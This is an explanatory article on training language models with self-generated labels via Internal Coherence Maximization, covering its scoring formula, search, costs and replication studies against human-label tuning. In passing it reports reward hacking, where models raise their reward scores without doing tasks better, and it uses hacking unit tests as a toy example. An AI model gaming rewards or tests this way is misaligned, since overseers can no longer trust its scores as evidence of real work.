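# Training language models on their own most coherent judgements, compared with tuning on human labels

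## Human labels, answer keys and self-made labels

AI assistants learn much of their behaviour from people who write sample answers or mark which of two answers is better. In a newer family of methods, the model labels a set of examples itself, an algorithm searches for the labels that fit together best, and training then uses those labels as if a person had supplied them. The best-known algorithm of this kind is Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), from Wen, Ankner and colleagues' *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). ICM's results are all comparisons with other kinds of training, so this section describes those other kinds first.

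### From text predictor to assistant

A pretrained model, or base model, is a network trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. It learns a lot this way, but it isn't trained to be helpful. Given the question "What is the capital of Peru?", it may answer, or it may continue with a question about the capital of Chile, because quizzes often list similar questions one after another.

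The usual remedy is preference tuning. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the team used these rankings, over some 33,000 prompts, to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. The last step used no new human labels. The language model wrote responses to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores.

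Turning rankings into numbers takes an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

If one response scores one point higher than another, contractors should prefer it about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible. The reinforcement learning step also penalizes drifting far from the starting model, because the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on.

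Tuning on human labels had a large effect in Ouyang and colleagues' study. Their labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the separate reward model is unnecessary. Their method, DPO, uses the preference pairs to adjust the language model directly, so that the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. With or without a reward model, the training data consists of pairs of responses with one marked as preferred, and the mathematics doesn't require a person to have marked it.

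### Four sources of a training signal

Papers in this area use words like "supervision" and "ground truth" loosely, which causes a lot of confusion. It helps to distinguish between golden labels, human labels, checkable rewards and labels that the model makes itself.

A golden label is the label a benchmark treats as correct. Some are more reliable than others. Wen and colleagues labelled solutions to maths problems by checking the final answer and having another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, check the intermediate steps against the benchmark's worked solution. For comparisons of two chatbot responses, they took the majority vote of four people.

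A human label is one person's judgement and reflects that person's mistakes and preferences. The training half of the same chatbot dataset has one such label per pair. So a method that "beats human labels" on this dataset predicts the vote of four people better than training on individual people's labels does. That is a real achievement, but it is still measured against human judgements.

With checkable rewards, nobody has to read the model's response to score it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes the standard form. The model puts its final answer to a maths problem in a box and a program compares it with the known answer, or a compiler runs the model's code against a set of tests. DeepSeek's engineers did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because they had seen reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise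 its score without doing the task better. Somebody still has to supply the answer or write the tests for each new problem. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, therefore class this kind of reward as human supervision of individual examples, even where the scoring is fully automatic.

Self-made labels come from the model's own outputs. ICM produces verdicts such as "true" or "false" on a set of claims. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a majority vote. They sample 64 answers to a question, take the most frequent one as the label, and give a reward of 1 to every answer that matches it and 0 to the rest. Other methods reward the model for being confident. In all of these methods, nothing outside the model confirms that the answer is right. Yang and colleagues point out that a high probability under the model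 does not establish that an answer is correct.

Real training pipelines mix these sources. To teach DeepSeek-R1 to be helpful, the engineers built 66,000 preference pairs and had DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from the same company, judge each pair four times with the order of the responses shuffled. They kept only pairs with a clear winner. These labels came from neither human contractors nor the model being trained. The term "self-made" describes where the labels come from, but doesn't specify how the model was trained beforehand. Zuo and colleagues ran their majority vote on both pretrained and instruction-tuned models, whereas ICM's main experiments start only from pretrained models.

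### GRPO takes any of these signals

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is an optimisation algorithm, a rule for updating the model once its answers have been given rewards. It is often mentioned alongside checkable rewards, but it is not itself a kind of reward. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a reward function gives answer $i$ a number $r_i$. GRPO then computes the answer's advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean}(r)) / \text{std}(r)$, which measures how far its reward is above or below the group average, in units of the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. For example, if four of sixteen answers get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the average is 0.25, each of the four has an advantage of about 1.73, and each of the other twelve has about −0.58. If all sixteen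 get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question. The older algorithm PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) needs an extra network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory, but according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it is often run with far more samples per prompt.

The GRPO formula works on any list of numbers. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, applied it to scores from a learned reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* applied it to checkable rewards. In a later stage of 1,700 steps, it added preference reward models for the final 400, and warned that more steps with the preference signal could lead to reward hacking. Zuo and colleagues used rewards based on majority votes.

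Researchers can also keep the training signal fixed and change the algorithm. When Zuo and colleagues replaced GRPO with PPO or PRIME, the learning curves on one maths benchmark stayed close together. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pairs majority-vote labels with a version of DPO. To interpret a claim that a method "beats GRPO", readers therefore need to know which reward GRPO was using.

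### Why do without human labels?

Cost is the obvious reason to avoid human labels. According to Wen and colleagues, the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 took nearly 30,000 human demonstrations and 3 million human preference judgements. Longer outputs cost more to label because someone has to read pages of reasoning before judging them, and expert labellers are expensive.

Human labels also contain errors. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data had passed a screening test, and they agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues considered this quite high, and it matches the roughly 73% agreement among researchers in an earlier project on summaries. Reward models trained on the contractors' choices predicted the choices of the same labellers 72.4% of the time, and those of labellers outside the training group 69.6% of the time. Disagreement doesn't always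 mean that someone is wrong, because two people can reasonably want different things from a response. Random errors average out with enough labels, but collecting more of the same labels won't correct errors that labellers share. A model can learn to copy the mistakes in human demonstrations or to exploit the flaws in human feedback.

For AI safety, the most important reason is that people cannot judge some tasks at all. If a model becomes better than its overseers at a task, tuning it on their labels may pull it down to their level or reward answers that merely look good. Wen and colleagues built a small stand-in for this situation. They showed annotators two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which one the man was more likely to have written. The annotators got 60% of the test pairs right, compared with 50% for random guessing. A model tuned on the true answers got about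 80%.

The example also shows why this argument is hard to test. The researchers could measure the gap only because the bloggers had stated their gender, which provided an answer key. There may be no key for the tasks that worry people, such as checking a long proof or a large body of code that no human fully understands. Paying for more careful labels can ease the first two problems but does much less for this one. Researchers have to draw conclusions about these tasks from evidence on tasks with known answers.

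### Judging an answer and producing one

A model can be good at marking finished solutions as right or wrong but poor at writing them, or the reverse. Scores on the two tasks are also not on the same scale, because guessing succeeds at different rates. A model that guesses will pick the better of two responses half the time, but it will correctly answer a contest problem whose answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 only about once in a thousand tries.

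ICM makes labels for training a model to judge answers. Majority voting makes labels from answers the model generates, so it needs answers short enough to match. Sixty-four samples can agree on "42", but no two essays will be the same. A model trained to judge can serve as the reward model for training another model to generate answers, but success at judging doesn't show that this second step will work.

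These are the benchmarks that come up most:

| Benchmark | What the model faces | Job |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school maths word problems | Producing |
| GSM8K-verification | Model-written solutions to GSM8K problems, to mark as correct or incorrect | Judging |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions; in the ICM experiments, proposed answers to mark as correct or incorrect | Judging |
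| Alpaca comparisons | A user's request and two responses; which is more helpful and harmless? | Judging |
| RewardBench | Prompts with a better and a worse response each, as a test of reward models | Mostly judging |
| MATH-500 | 500 competition maths problems | Producing |
| AIME | Problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard school contest with whole-number answers | Producing |
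| Arena Hard | Difficult open-ended requests; another language model compares the response with a baseline model's | Producing |

Wen and colleagues report two results under the name RewardBench, and only the first measures how well a model judges responses. For the first, they used the benchmark in the normal way, measuring how often their reward models picked the better response. For the second, they had two trained assistants answer the benchmark's prompts and a reward model from Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus score the answers.

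### Zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuning

A zero-shot prompt contains the task and no solved examples. A few-shot prompt puts some labelled examples before the question, and the model picks up the pattern from them without any change to its weights. A prompt with very many examples is called "many-shot"; Wen and colleagues fitted 160 Alpaca comparisons into one. Fine-tuning does change the weights, and in the same experiments it took three passes over between 2,000 and 2,600 labelled examples. Few-shot prompting and fine-tuning both need labels, which can be golden, human or self-made, so the three kinds of label can be compared like for like.

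Zero-shot scores are a poor guide to what a pretrained model can do. With a zero-shot prompt, the Llama pretrained models in the ICM experiments scored about 60% on TruthfulQA, 50% on Alpaca and 48% on GSM8K-verification, which Wen and colleagues describe as close to guessing. The same models do far better after fine-tuning on a couple of thousand labels. That is little data for teaching a model what truth or arithmetic is, so it is more likely that the models already had most of the ability and the prompt failed to bring it out. Researchers call bringing out an existing ability elicitation. GPT-3 showed a milder version of the same effect. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt.

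A zero-shot baseline can still depend on human labels. One baseline in the ICM paper is a commercial chat model with a zero-shot prompt, and such models are trained on many human judgements. A method that "beats zero-shot" may therefore have beaten either a pretrained model that performed near chance or a chat model, which is much harder to beat.

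## Scoring a set of labels and searching for the best one

ICM scores how well a set of labels fits together and searches for a set with a high score. The score rises when the model can predict the labels from one another and falls when labels contradict one another.

### Predicting each label from the others

Wen and colleagues turn every task into claims that are either true or false. A maths example consists of a problem, a proposed solution and the unfinished sentence "I think this Claim is". For a comparison of two chatbot responses, the claim is that response A is more helpful and harmless than response B. To predict the label of one example, ICM puts it at the end of a few-shot prompt made from other examples and their current labels. It then reads the probabilities the model assigns to "True" and "False" as the next word.

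ICM does this for every example in turn, each time with all the other labels in the prompt. The mutual predictability of a labelled set $D$ is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the pretrained model, $x_i$ for an example, $y_i$ for its current label, and $D \setminus (x_i, y_i)$ for the rest of the labelled set. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the best possible total is 0. A label that the model predicts with probability 0.9 contributes −0.105, a label at 0.5 contributes −0.693, and a label at 0.01 contributes −4.6. So a single label at 0.01 lowers the total about as much as 44 labels at 0.9.

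If someone labelled the maths solutions by tossing a coin, the labels in the prompt would follow no rule, and the model could hardly predict the missing one better than chance. If the labels track correctness, a model with some grasp of arithmetic can work out from the examples what "True" means here and predict the missing label confidently. A commenter on the forum post in which Wen and colleagues announced ICM described the idea as a search for the consistent labels with the best cross-validation result. In ordinary cross-validation, a statistician looks for a good model by fitting it to most of the data and testing it on the rest, whereas ICM keeps the model fixed and searches for good labels instead.

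Mutual predictability is closely related to the joint probability of all the labels, but the two can rank sets of labels differently. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) bases its theory on the joint probability, which is the probability of the first label, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. The paper describes ICM's objective as a bidirectional variant, because each label in any pair helps to predict the other.

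Mutual predictability can miss that one labelling is much more probable than another, as an invented case with two claims shows. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to both claims being true, 0.1 to both being false, and 0 to a mixture. "True, True" is then nine times as probable as "False, False". But once either label is in the prompt, the other follows with certainty, so both labellings get a perfect mutual predictability of 0. Qiu and colleagues note that philosophers have raised a similar worry about circularity in debates over whether beliefs can support one another. ICM's search probably makes up for some of this, because it begins with very few labels in the prompt, when the model's own leanings have the most influence.

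### Penalizing contradictions

There is an easy way to get a high mutual predictability. If every label in the prompt is "True", the model will tend to predict "True" for the next claim, whatever the claim is. ICM therefore adds simple rules about which labels can go together. Two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be right, and response A can't be better than response B while B is better than A. ICM counts the violations:

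$$\mathcal{I}(D) = \sum_i \sum_j c(x_i, y_i, x_j, y_j)$$

In this formula, $c$ has to be 1 when two labels contradict each other and 0 otherwise. The paper describes $c$ as a check on whether the labels are consistent, which would make the sum count consistent pairs instead of contradictions. The double sum goes over ordered pairs, so it counts each contradiction twice, once for claim 1 against claim 2 and once for claim 2 against claim 1.

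Applying the rules to maths problems and response comparisons without knowing which answer is right requires only a record of which claims belong to the same question and, for maths, the final answer that each solution reaches.

For TruthfulQA, by contrast, the consistency rule uses the golden labels, as Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues explain in a LessWrong post about their attempt to reproduce ICM and compare it with simpler methods. Two answers to a question must get the same label if the benchmark labels them the same way, and opposite labels if it doesn't. Their example is a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host its country's government, with London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg among the proposed answers. The benchmark gives all four the same label, so ICM must accept or reject them together. If the model recognizes one obvious mistake, the rule also gives it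 the correct labels for the other three. ICM therefore gets some information from the answer key, although it is supposed to work without one.

The maths rule also allows ICM to label every solution in GSM8K-verification "False", because it only forbids two different answers from both being true. For comparisons, Wen and colleagues' example of the scoring function requires a claim and its reverse to have opposite labels, which rules out labelling everything "False" as well as everything "True".

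### A worked example

The full score combines the two terms:

$$U(D) = \alpha \cdot \mathcal{P}_\theta(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions. Wen and colleagues always start with $\alpha = 50$. They illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
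4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are small programs that check whether code works, and hacking them means getting code to pass without doing its job. Claims 1 and 2 must have opposite labels, and so must claims 3 and 4. Wen and colleagues give no probabilities for this example, so the table below uses invented ones. For simplicity, the four labels in each row have the same probability.

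| Labels of claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label (illustrative) | 50 × predictability | Violations, counted in both orders | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True (sensible) | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False (inverted) | 0.70 | −71.3 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, True, True, False (mixed) | 0.40 | −183.3 | 0 | −183.3 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

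None of the first three rows contains a contradiction, so the consistency rules can't separate them, but predictability can. A model that has learned what people mean by "harmless" will predict labels that favour honesty and correct code more easily than labels that favour their opposites. The mixed labelling will be the hardest to predict, because its first two labels follow one idea of harmlessness and its last two follow another.

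However, "all true" gets the highest score, even though it is useless. A contradiction between two claims lowers the score by only 2 points. At $\alpha = 50$, a rise of 0.04 in the sum of the logarithms offsets that, and raising the probability of a single label from 0.90 to 0.94 is enough. With the probabilities in the table, the sensible labels would score higher than "all true" only if $\alpha$ were below about 18.5, and Wen and colleagues report using 50, 30 and 20. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because both terms grow in proportion to the number of claims. Codelion's *Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM)* (2025), a third-party implementation, defaults to an $\alpha$ of 100, which gives contradictions even less relative weight.

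This outcome depends on the score being a sum. Wen and colleagues define it that way in their paper, and *Unsupervised Elicitation*, the summary by Wen, Ankner and colleagues on Anthropic's alignment blog, gives the same formula. If an implementation divided the total by the number of labels instead, the sensible labels would win, scoring −5.3 against −6.6 for "all true". Their lead would also grow with the dataset, because the average stays about the same size while the number of contradictions increases. Anyone who reruns ICM or compares two implementations needs to check which version the code computes, since the same value of $\alpha$ has a quite different effect in each.

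### Searching for a good set

There are $2^{2048}$ ways to label 2,048 claims "True" or "False", a number with 617 digits, so no computer can score them all. ICM instead builds up a labelled set step by step, using a method inspired by simulated annealing. Simulated annealing is a family of search methods that accept many changes for the worse at first and fewer over time, which helps them escape mediocre solutions early on. It is named after the slow cooling of hot metal, and the number that controls how many bad changes are accepted is called the temperature.

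ICM starts by randomly labelling a few examples, usually eight. With none, the model would have only a zero-shot prompt and predict at close to chance. Wen and colleagues also tried starting with a label on every example, either random or predicted zero-shot, but the search often got stuck in a poor labelling. Eight examples are enough to show the model what the task looks like, and they leave few wrong labels for later steps to correct. All eight random labels will be wrong about once in 256 runs. Wen and colleagues tested this case on TruthfulQA, and accuracy fell only moderately.

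At each step, the algorithm draws an example at random. The example may already have a label, so the search can correct earlier mistakes. An unlabelled example that is related to a labelled one, such as a second solution to the same maths problem, is much more likely to be drawn (Wen and colleagues suggest a factor of 100), because ICM can apply the consistency rules to it straight away. The algorithm then gives the example whichever label is more probable under the model, given all the other labels.

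A new label may contradict an old one, and ICM deals with this before deciding whether to keep the new label. Suppose the search has labelled claim 1 false, claim 2 true and, mistakenly, claim 3 true. If the model gives each of these labels a probability of 0.7 (again an invented figure), the score is −53.5. ICM then draws claim 4, and the model predicts "True", which is correct but contradicts the label on claim 3. If the four labels also had a probability of 0.7 each, adding the new label without resolving the contradiction would lower the score to −73.3, and the search would reject this correct label 86% of the time even at its highest temperature.

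ICM takes the contradictory pair, tries the combinations that the rules allow, and picks the one with the highest score. "Claim 3 false, claim 4 true" fits well with the labels on claims 1 and 2 and, at 0.9 per label, scores −21.1. ICM compares the new score with the old one only after this step, and it then accepts the correct label for claim 4 and the correction to claim 3.

Wen and colleagues added this repair step because maximizing the score left many contradictions in the labels, as the "all true" row would suggest. In the paper's pseudocode, however, ICM replaces a contradictory pair only if the replacement raises the score. If the search had already reached "all true" at −14.3, changing one pair to "False, True" could easily make the labels less predictable and lower the score, so the contradiction would stay. The repair step therefore helps mainly because ICM runs it on the starting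 labels before the search begins and again after each new label. This way, ICM usually deals with contradictions while there are few of them and before the prompt fills up with identical labels.

### Accepting or rejecting a change

Let $\Delta$ be the change in score after any repairs. If $\Delta$ is positive, ICM keeps the new labels. If it isn't, ICM keeps them with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. At step $n$ of the search, the temperature is

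$$T = \max\left(T_{\min},\; \frac{T_0}{1 + \beta \log n}\right)$$

with $T_0 = 10$, $\beta = 0.99$ and $T_{\min} = 0.01$ in the paper. With natural logarithms, this gives the following values:

| Step | Temperature | Chance of keeping a change that costs 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 61% |
| 10 | 3.0 | 19% |
| 100 | 1.8 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2% |

Most of the cooling happens in the first hundred steps. Reaching the minimum temperature would take around $10^{438}$ steps, so the minimum has no effect in practice.

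A larger $\alpha$ also makes the search stricter, because it magnifies every change in predictability while the temperature stays the same. If a change lowered the sum of the logarithms by 0.105 at step 100, ICM would keep it about 5% of the time with $\alpha = 50$ and about 31% of the time with $\alpha = 20$. Wen and colleagues say that a large $\alpha$ usually gives better labels but can make the search reject new ones too often, in which case they lowered it to 30 or 20. They based this on the speed of the search on the training data and didn't look at any validation data. Choosing the setting with the best accuracy would have required correct labels, which would have undermined the method's claim to be unsupervised.

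Whether the score is a sum or an average also matters here. In a plain sum, a new label adds a negative number, so it can raise the score only by making the other labels easier to predict or by allowing a repair. A label predicted with probability 0.9 lowers the score by 5.3 points when $\alpha$ is 50, and at step 100 ICM usually rejects a loss of that size. But small gains on the other labels can offset it. If the set already has 100 labels at 0.900, raising each to 0.901 would be more than enough. Such gains are plausible early on, while extra examples still make the task clearer, but less so once the prompt has plenty. With an average, a new label that is as predictable as the rest leaves the score unchanged, and ICM keeps it.

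In a test on 128 examples, Wen and colleagues found that the search took 2.0 steps per label on Alpaca, 2.5 on TruthfulQA and 3.9 on GSM8K-verification, so roughly a quarter to a half of steps added a label. This rate would fit a score that averages over the labels, or one that sums over them if new labels often make the others more predictable.

The result of a single search depends on the random starting labels and the order in which examples come up. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), which uses ICM to infer what someone with a given set of values would think about various issues, runs the search from several random seeds and keeps the highest-scoring labelling. Choosing this way needs no answer key, because the score comes entirely from the model. But the choice is only as good as the score, so if a degenerate labelling like "all true" outscored the rest,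 the procedure would select it.

### Model calls and running times

Choosing a label for an example takes a single model call, meaning one pass of a prompt through the network. Deciding whether to keep the label is far more expensive, because ICM has to score the whole set again. With $m$ labels in the set, that takes $m$ calls, since each label needs its own prompt with that label left out. If the set grows from one label to $n$ and ICM scores it once at each size, the total is

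$$1 + 2 + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

This comes to about 33,000 calls for 256 examples and 2.1 million for 2,048, so eight times as much data takes about 64 times as many calls. Shrivastava and colleagues make the same estimate, an average of at least $n/2$ calls per example. The real number is higher because ICM also scores the labels it rejects, and each repair requires scoring at least two more versions of the set.

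The prompts also get longer. If each of the $m$ calls reads about $m$ examples, the total text grows with the cube of $n$. For 256 examples, the model would read about 5.6 million examples in total, counting repeats. Software can avoid some of this work by storing intermediate results when several prompts start with the same text.

Shrivastava and colleagues called ICM's computing demands prohibitive. Labelling 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model took hours on four H200s, high-end Nvidia chips for data centres. They compared this with bootstrapping, in which the model's predictions from one round become the worked examples in its prompt for the next. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples from the same dataset in about 40 minutes with up to 128 examples in the prompt, and in a few minutes with up to 32. Its number of model calls grows only in proportion to the size of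 the dataset, because it never scores the set of labels as a whole. Shrivastava and colleagues had confirmed with Wen and colleagues that they were using the ICM settings behind the published results, so unusual settings don't explain the slow runs.

*Replication of Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM)*, by mychiffonn, describes a much smaller and faster experiment that left out the repair step, labelled 100 TruthfulQA examples and used them as a few-shot prompt. The instructions give an estimate of around 30 to 40 minutes for the test set if ICM still has to produce the labels. The model ran on a commercial service, so this estimate is a poor guide to ICM's speed on the hardware that Shrivastava and colleagues used.

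Labelling the data in batches can reduce the number of calls. Eight separate batches of 256 examples would take a minimum of about 263,000 calls, compared with 2.1 million for one set of 2,048. With a fixed batch size, the total grows only in proportion to the dataset. The disadvantage is that labels in different batches can't help to predict one another, so the score would not penalise a labelling in which "True" means different things in different batches.

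Qiu and colleagues propose a different search, Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly picks an example and randomly draws a new label for it using the model's probabilities given all the other current labels. Updating a true-or-false label takes just one model call, however large the set is, because the method has no acceptance test and doesn't calculate a total score. Qiu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, it converges to a distribution concentrated on highly coherent labellings. It may have to visit each example many times, so how many calls it saves over ICM depends on how quickly it converges.

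### Splitting the data into folds

Basic ICM also needs all the labelled examples to fit into one prompt. Wen and colleagues listed this as a limitation in their blog post, since long inputs leave room for only a few examples. A single example in the data Anthropic uses to train its chatbots can be thousands of tokens long. To label 5,000 comparisons for a reward model based on Claude 4 Sonnet, Wen and colleagues used a variant of ICM that fine-tunes the model on the labels instead of putting them in the prompt.

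An exact copy of mutual predictability would now require 5,000 fine-tuned models, each trained on all the labels except one. The variant leaves out a group of labels at a time, so that many examples can share a model:

1. The pretrained model labels all the examples zero-shot, and a repair step removes the contradictions.
2. The algorithm splits the examples at random into groups, called folds.
3. For each fold, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on the labels in all the other folds, uses that copy to relabel the fold, and repairs any contradictions.
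4. It merges the new labels and fine-tunes the model on all of them.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds.

With ten folds, for example, each copy would train on 4,500 comparisons and relabel the other 500. Each round would take ten fine-tuning runs, which can go on at the same time, plus one on the merged labels. (The paper's text gives the number of parallel runs as the size of the dataset divided by the number of folds. That would be 500 in this example, which is actually the number of examples in a fold. The pseudocode trains one model per fold.)

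Claims that constrain one another always go into the same fold. If "A is better than B" were in the training data and "B is better than A" in the fold to be relabelled, the copy could predict the second label just by reversing the first. The prediction would then not test whether the label fits the rest of the data.

The repair step is simpler than in basic ICM, where the algorithm tries different combinations of labels and scores each one. Here, trying a combination would mean fine-tuning another model, so the variant keeps the label in each group of related claims that the model is most confident about and changes the others to agree with it. Suppose a copy labels both claim 1 and claim 2 from the earlier example "True", with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8. Claim 2 keeps its label, and claim 1 becomes "False". This method determines every label when a group consists of a claim and its mirror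 image. It may not do so for several solutions to one maths problem, because a confident "False" on one solution doesn't show which of the others is right, if any.

The variant never calculates $U(D)$, so it has no $\alpha$, no temperature and no test for accepting a change. New labels replace the old ones even if they make the whole set less coherent. The variant also starts with zero-shot labels on every example, one of the starting points that often trapped the basic search. Relabelling every example in each round may make it easier to recover from a bad start, but the copies still learn from any mistakes in the current labels.

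Running the algorithm for more than one round creates another problem. In the pseudocode, step 4 trains the model on the labels of every fold, and the next round's copies start from that model. The copies have already trained on the labels of the examples they are about to relabel, so they may repeat a memorized label even if the other examples support a different one. Starting each copy from the original pretrained model would avoid this.

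## Which parts matter, and whether the results replicate

Scoring the labels takes most of ICM's computing time, so it would be useful to know how much of the method's accuracy depends on the score and how much on faster parts, such as the consistency rules.

### Running ICM without the consistency rules

Wen and colleagues ran ICM without its logical consistency rules to see how much they contribute. On TruthfulQA, the results were only moderately worse, because the search seldom gave every claim the same label. On Alpaca, the search almost always labelled every comparison the same way. One possible reason is that the pretrained model represents what makes a claim true more clearly than what makes one chatbot response better than another. If so, a uniform labelling of the Alpaca comparisons would be easier to predict than any sensible one.

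Without the rules, the best runs were often as accurate as before, but results varied more because more runs collapsed. Wen and colleagues concluded that mutual predictability was the most important part of ICM, and suggested that it enforces subtler kinds of consistency than simple rules can express. However, this experiment removed only the rules. To measure what mutual predictability adds, they would also have needed to remove it and keep the rules.

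They also varied the labels that start the search, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TruthfulQA. Random starting labels led to about the same average accuracy as correct ones, with slightly more variation between runs. Starting labels that were all wrong caused only the moderate drop already mentioned. So the first few examples seem to help even when their labels are random.

### Simpler methods recover most of the gain

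In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, took the opposite approach and left out the score. They did this work through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Anthropic's fellowship programme. They listed five possible sources of ICM's accuracy and built cheap methods from the first four:

| Possible source of accuracy | Simple method based on it |
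|---|---|
| Seeing examples of the task, whatever their labels | Put a few examples with random labels into the prompt, half "True" and half "False" |
| Bootstrapping | Label some examples zero-shot, use these in 8-example prompts to label others, then repeat with longer prompts |
| Labelling easy examples before hard ones | Bootstrap, but out of every 512 predictions reuse only the 64 "True" and 64 "False" ones with the highest confidence |
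| Logical consistency | In each group of related claims, accept the one the model rates most likely to be true, and make the other labels agree with it |
| Mutual predictability | None |

They tested the methods on the same datasets and with the same sizes of Llama model as the original experiments. In one set of tests, they put the model's own labels in a few-shot prompt. In another, they had the model label 512 training examples, fine-tuned it on them, used the updated model to label the next 512, and continued this way for three passes over the data.

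Shrivastava and colleagues report most results as a share of the gap between an untrained model and one that uses golden labels. For example, if the untrained model scores 50% and golden labels raise this to 70%, a method that scores 65% recovers three quarters of the gap.

Few-shot prompts with random labels recovered between 53% and 93% of the gap to many-shot prompting with golden labels. Fine-tuning on labels from this method recovered between 62% and 96% of the gap to golden fine-tuning. These gains are large, given that random labels contain no information about which answers are right. But even wrongly labelled examples show the model that the task is to judge claims and that the next word should be "True" or "False".

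On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought the model within one percentage point of few-shot prompting with golden labels. Correct labels mattered more on GSM8K-verification. With random labels, accuracy levelled off at about 61% with four examples, whereas sixteen examples with golden labels raised it to about 68%. On the blog-post task, where the model must pick the post written by a man, predictions were significantly worse with random labels than with a zero-shot prompt.

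Bootstrapping closed much of the remaining gap. On TruthfulQA, each round brought accuracy closer to the level reached with golden labels. On GSM8K-verification, bootstrapping made little difference until the second round, and on Alpaca there was little left to gain. On the blog posts, one round was enough to match few-shot prompting with golden labels. More rounds or longer prompts added at most one or two points to few-shot accuracy and nothing to accuracy after fine-tuning.

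The experiments gave little support to the idea that ICM benefits from labelling easy examples first. On TruthfulQA, the model's most confident zero-shot predictions were much more accurate than its average ones, and reusing only those helped in the first round. On the other two main benchmarks, the most confident predictions were only slightly more accurate than average. After further rounds, selecting by confidence was not much better than ordinary bootstrapping on any of the three benchmarks.

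Logical consistency had a large effect in fine-tuning. Shrivastava and colleagues took zero-shot predictions, made them consistent and trained on the result, without bootstrapping. This almost matched fine-tuning on golden labels on Alpaca and GSM8K-verification, though not on TruthfulQA. They applied the consistency rules only to the training data. At test time, the rules would require several candidate answers to compare, which users may not have. They would also make the GSM8K-verification test too easy, because each problem comes with exactly one right and one wrong solution.

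Combining bootstrapping with consistency recovered 83% to 100% of the gap in few-shot prompting and 91% to 99% in fine-tuning. The method never calculates ICM's score, which keeps its compute use low.

When the gap between zero-shot and golden few-shot accuracy is small, closing a high percentage of it is still a small improvement. On the blog posts, Wen and colleagues reported zero-shot accuracy of about 65% and golden few-shot accuracy of about 80%, a gap of 15 points. Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% and 78%, a gap of 3 points, so each point is a third of the gap. They were unsure why their figures differed, but suggested that the prompt format might be partly responsible.

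### What is left for mutual predictability to explain

Shrivastava and colleagues' results are better evidence against the need to calculate the mutual predictability score than against the idea that labels should predict one another. As they acknowledge, bootstrapping often makes the whole set of labels more mutually predictable, because the model chooses each new label to fit those already in the prompt.

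The result from Shrivastava and colleagues also conflicts less with the original ablation than it first seems to. When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rules, their best runs were often just as good, and when Shrivastava and colleagues removed the score, accuracy stayed almost the same. Both results make sense if several methods can reach the same labels on these benchmarks. The pretrained model may need only a little help to recognize which concept the task is about.

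The ICM paper's comparison with Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) does not isolate the effect of mutual predictability. CCS is an older unsupervised method that relies on simple logical consistency. It trains a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activations so that a claim and its opposite get confident and opposite verdicts. ICM beat CCS by 10 to 28 percentage points on the three main benchmarks, but ICM also benefits from worked examples and fine-tuning, while CCS only uses the activations of an unchanged model.

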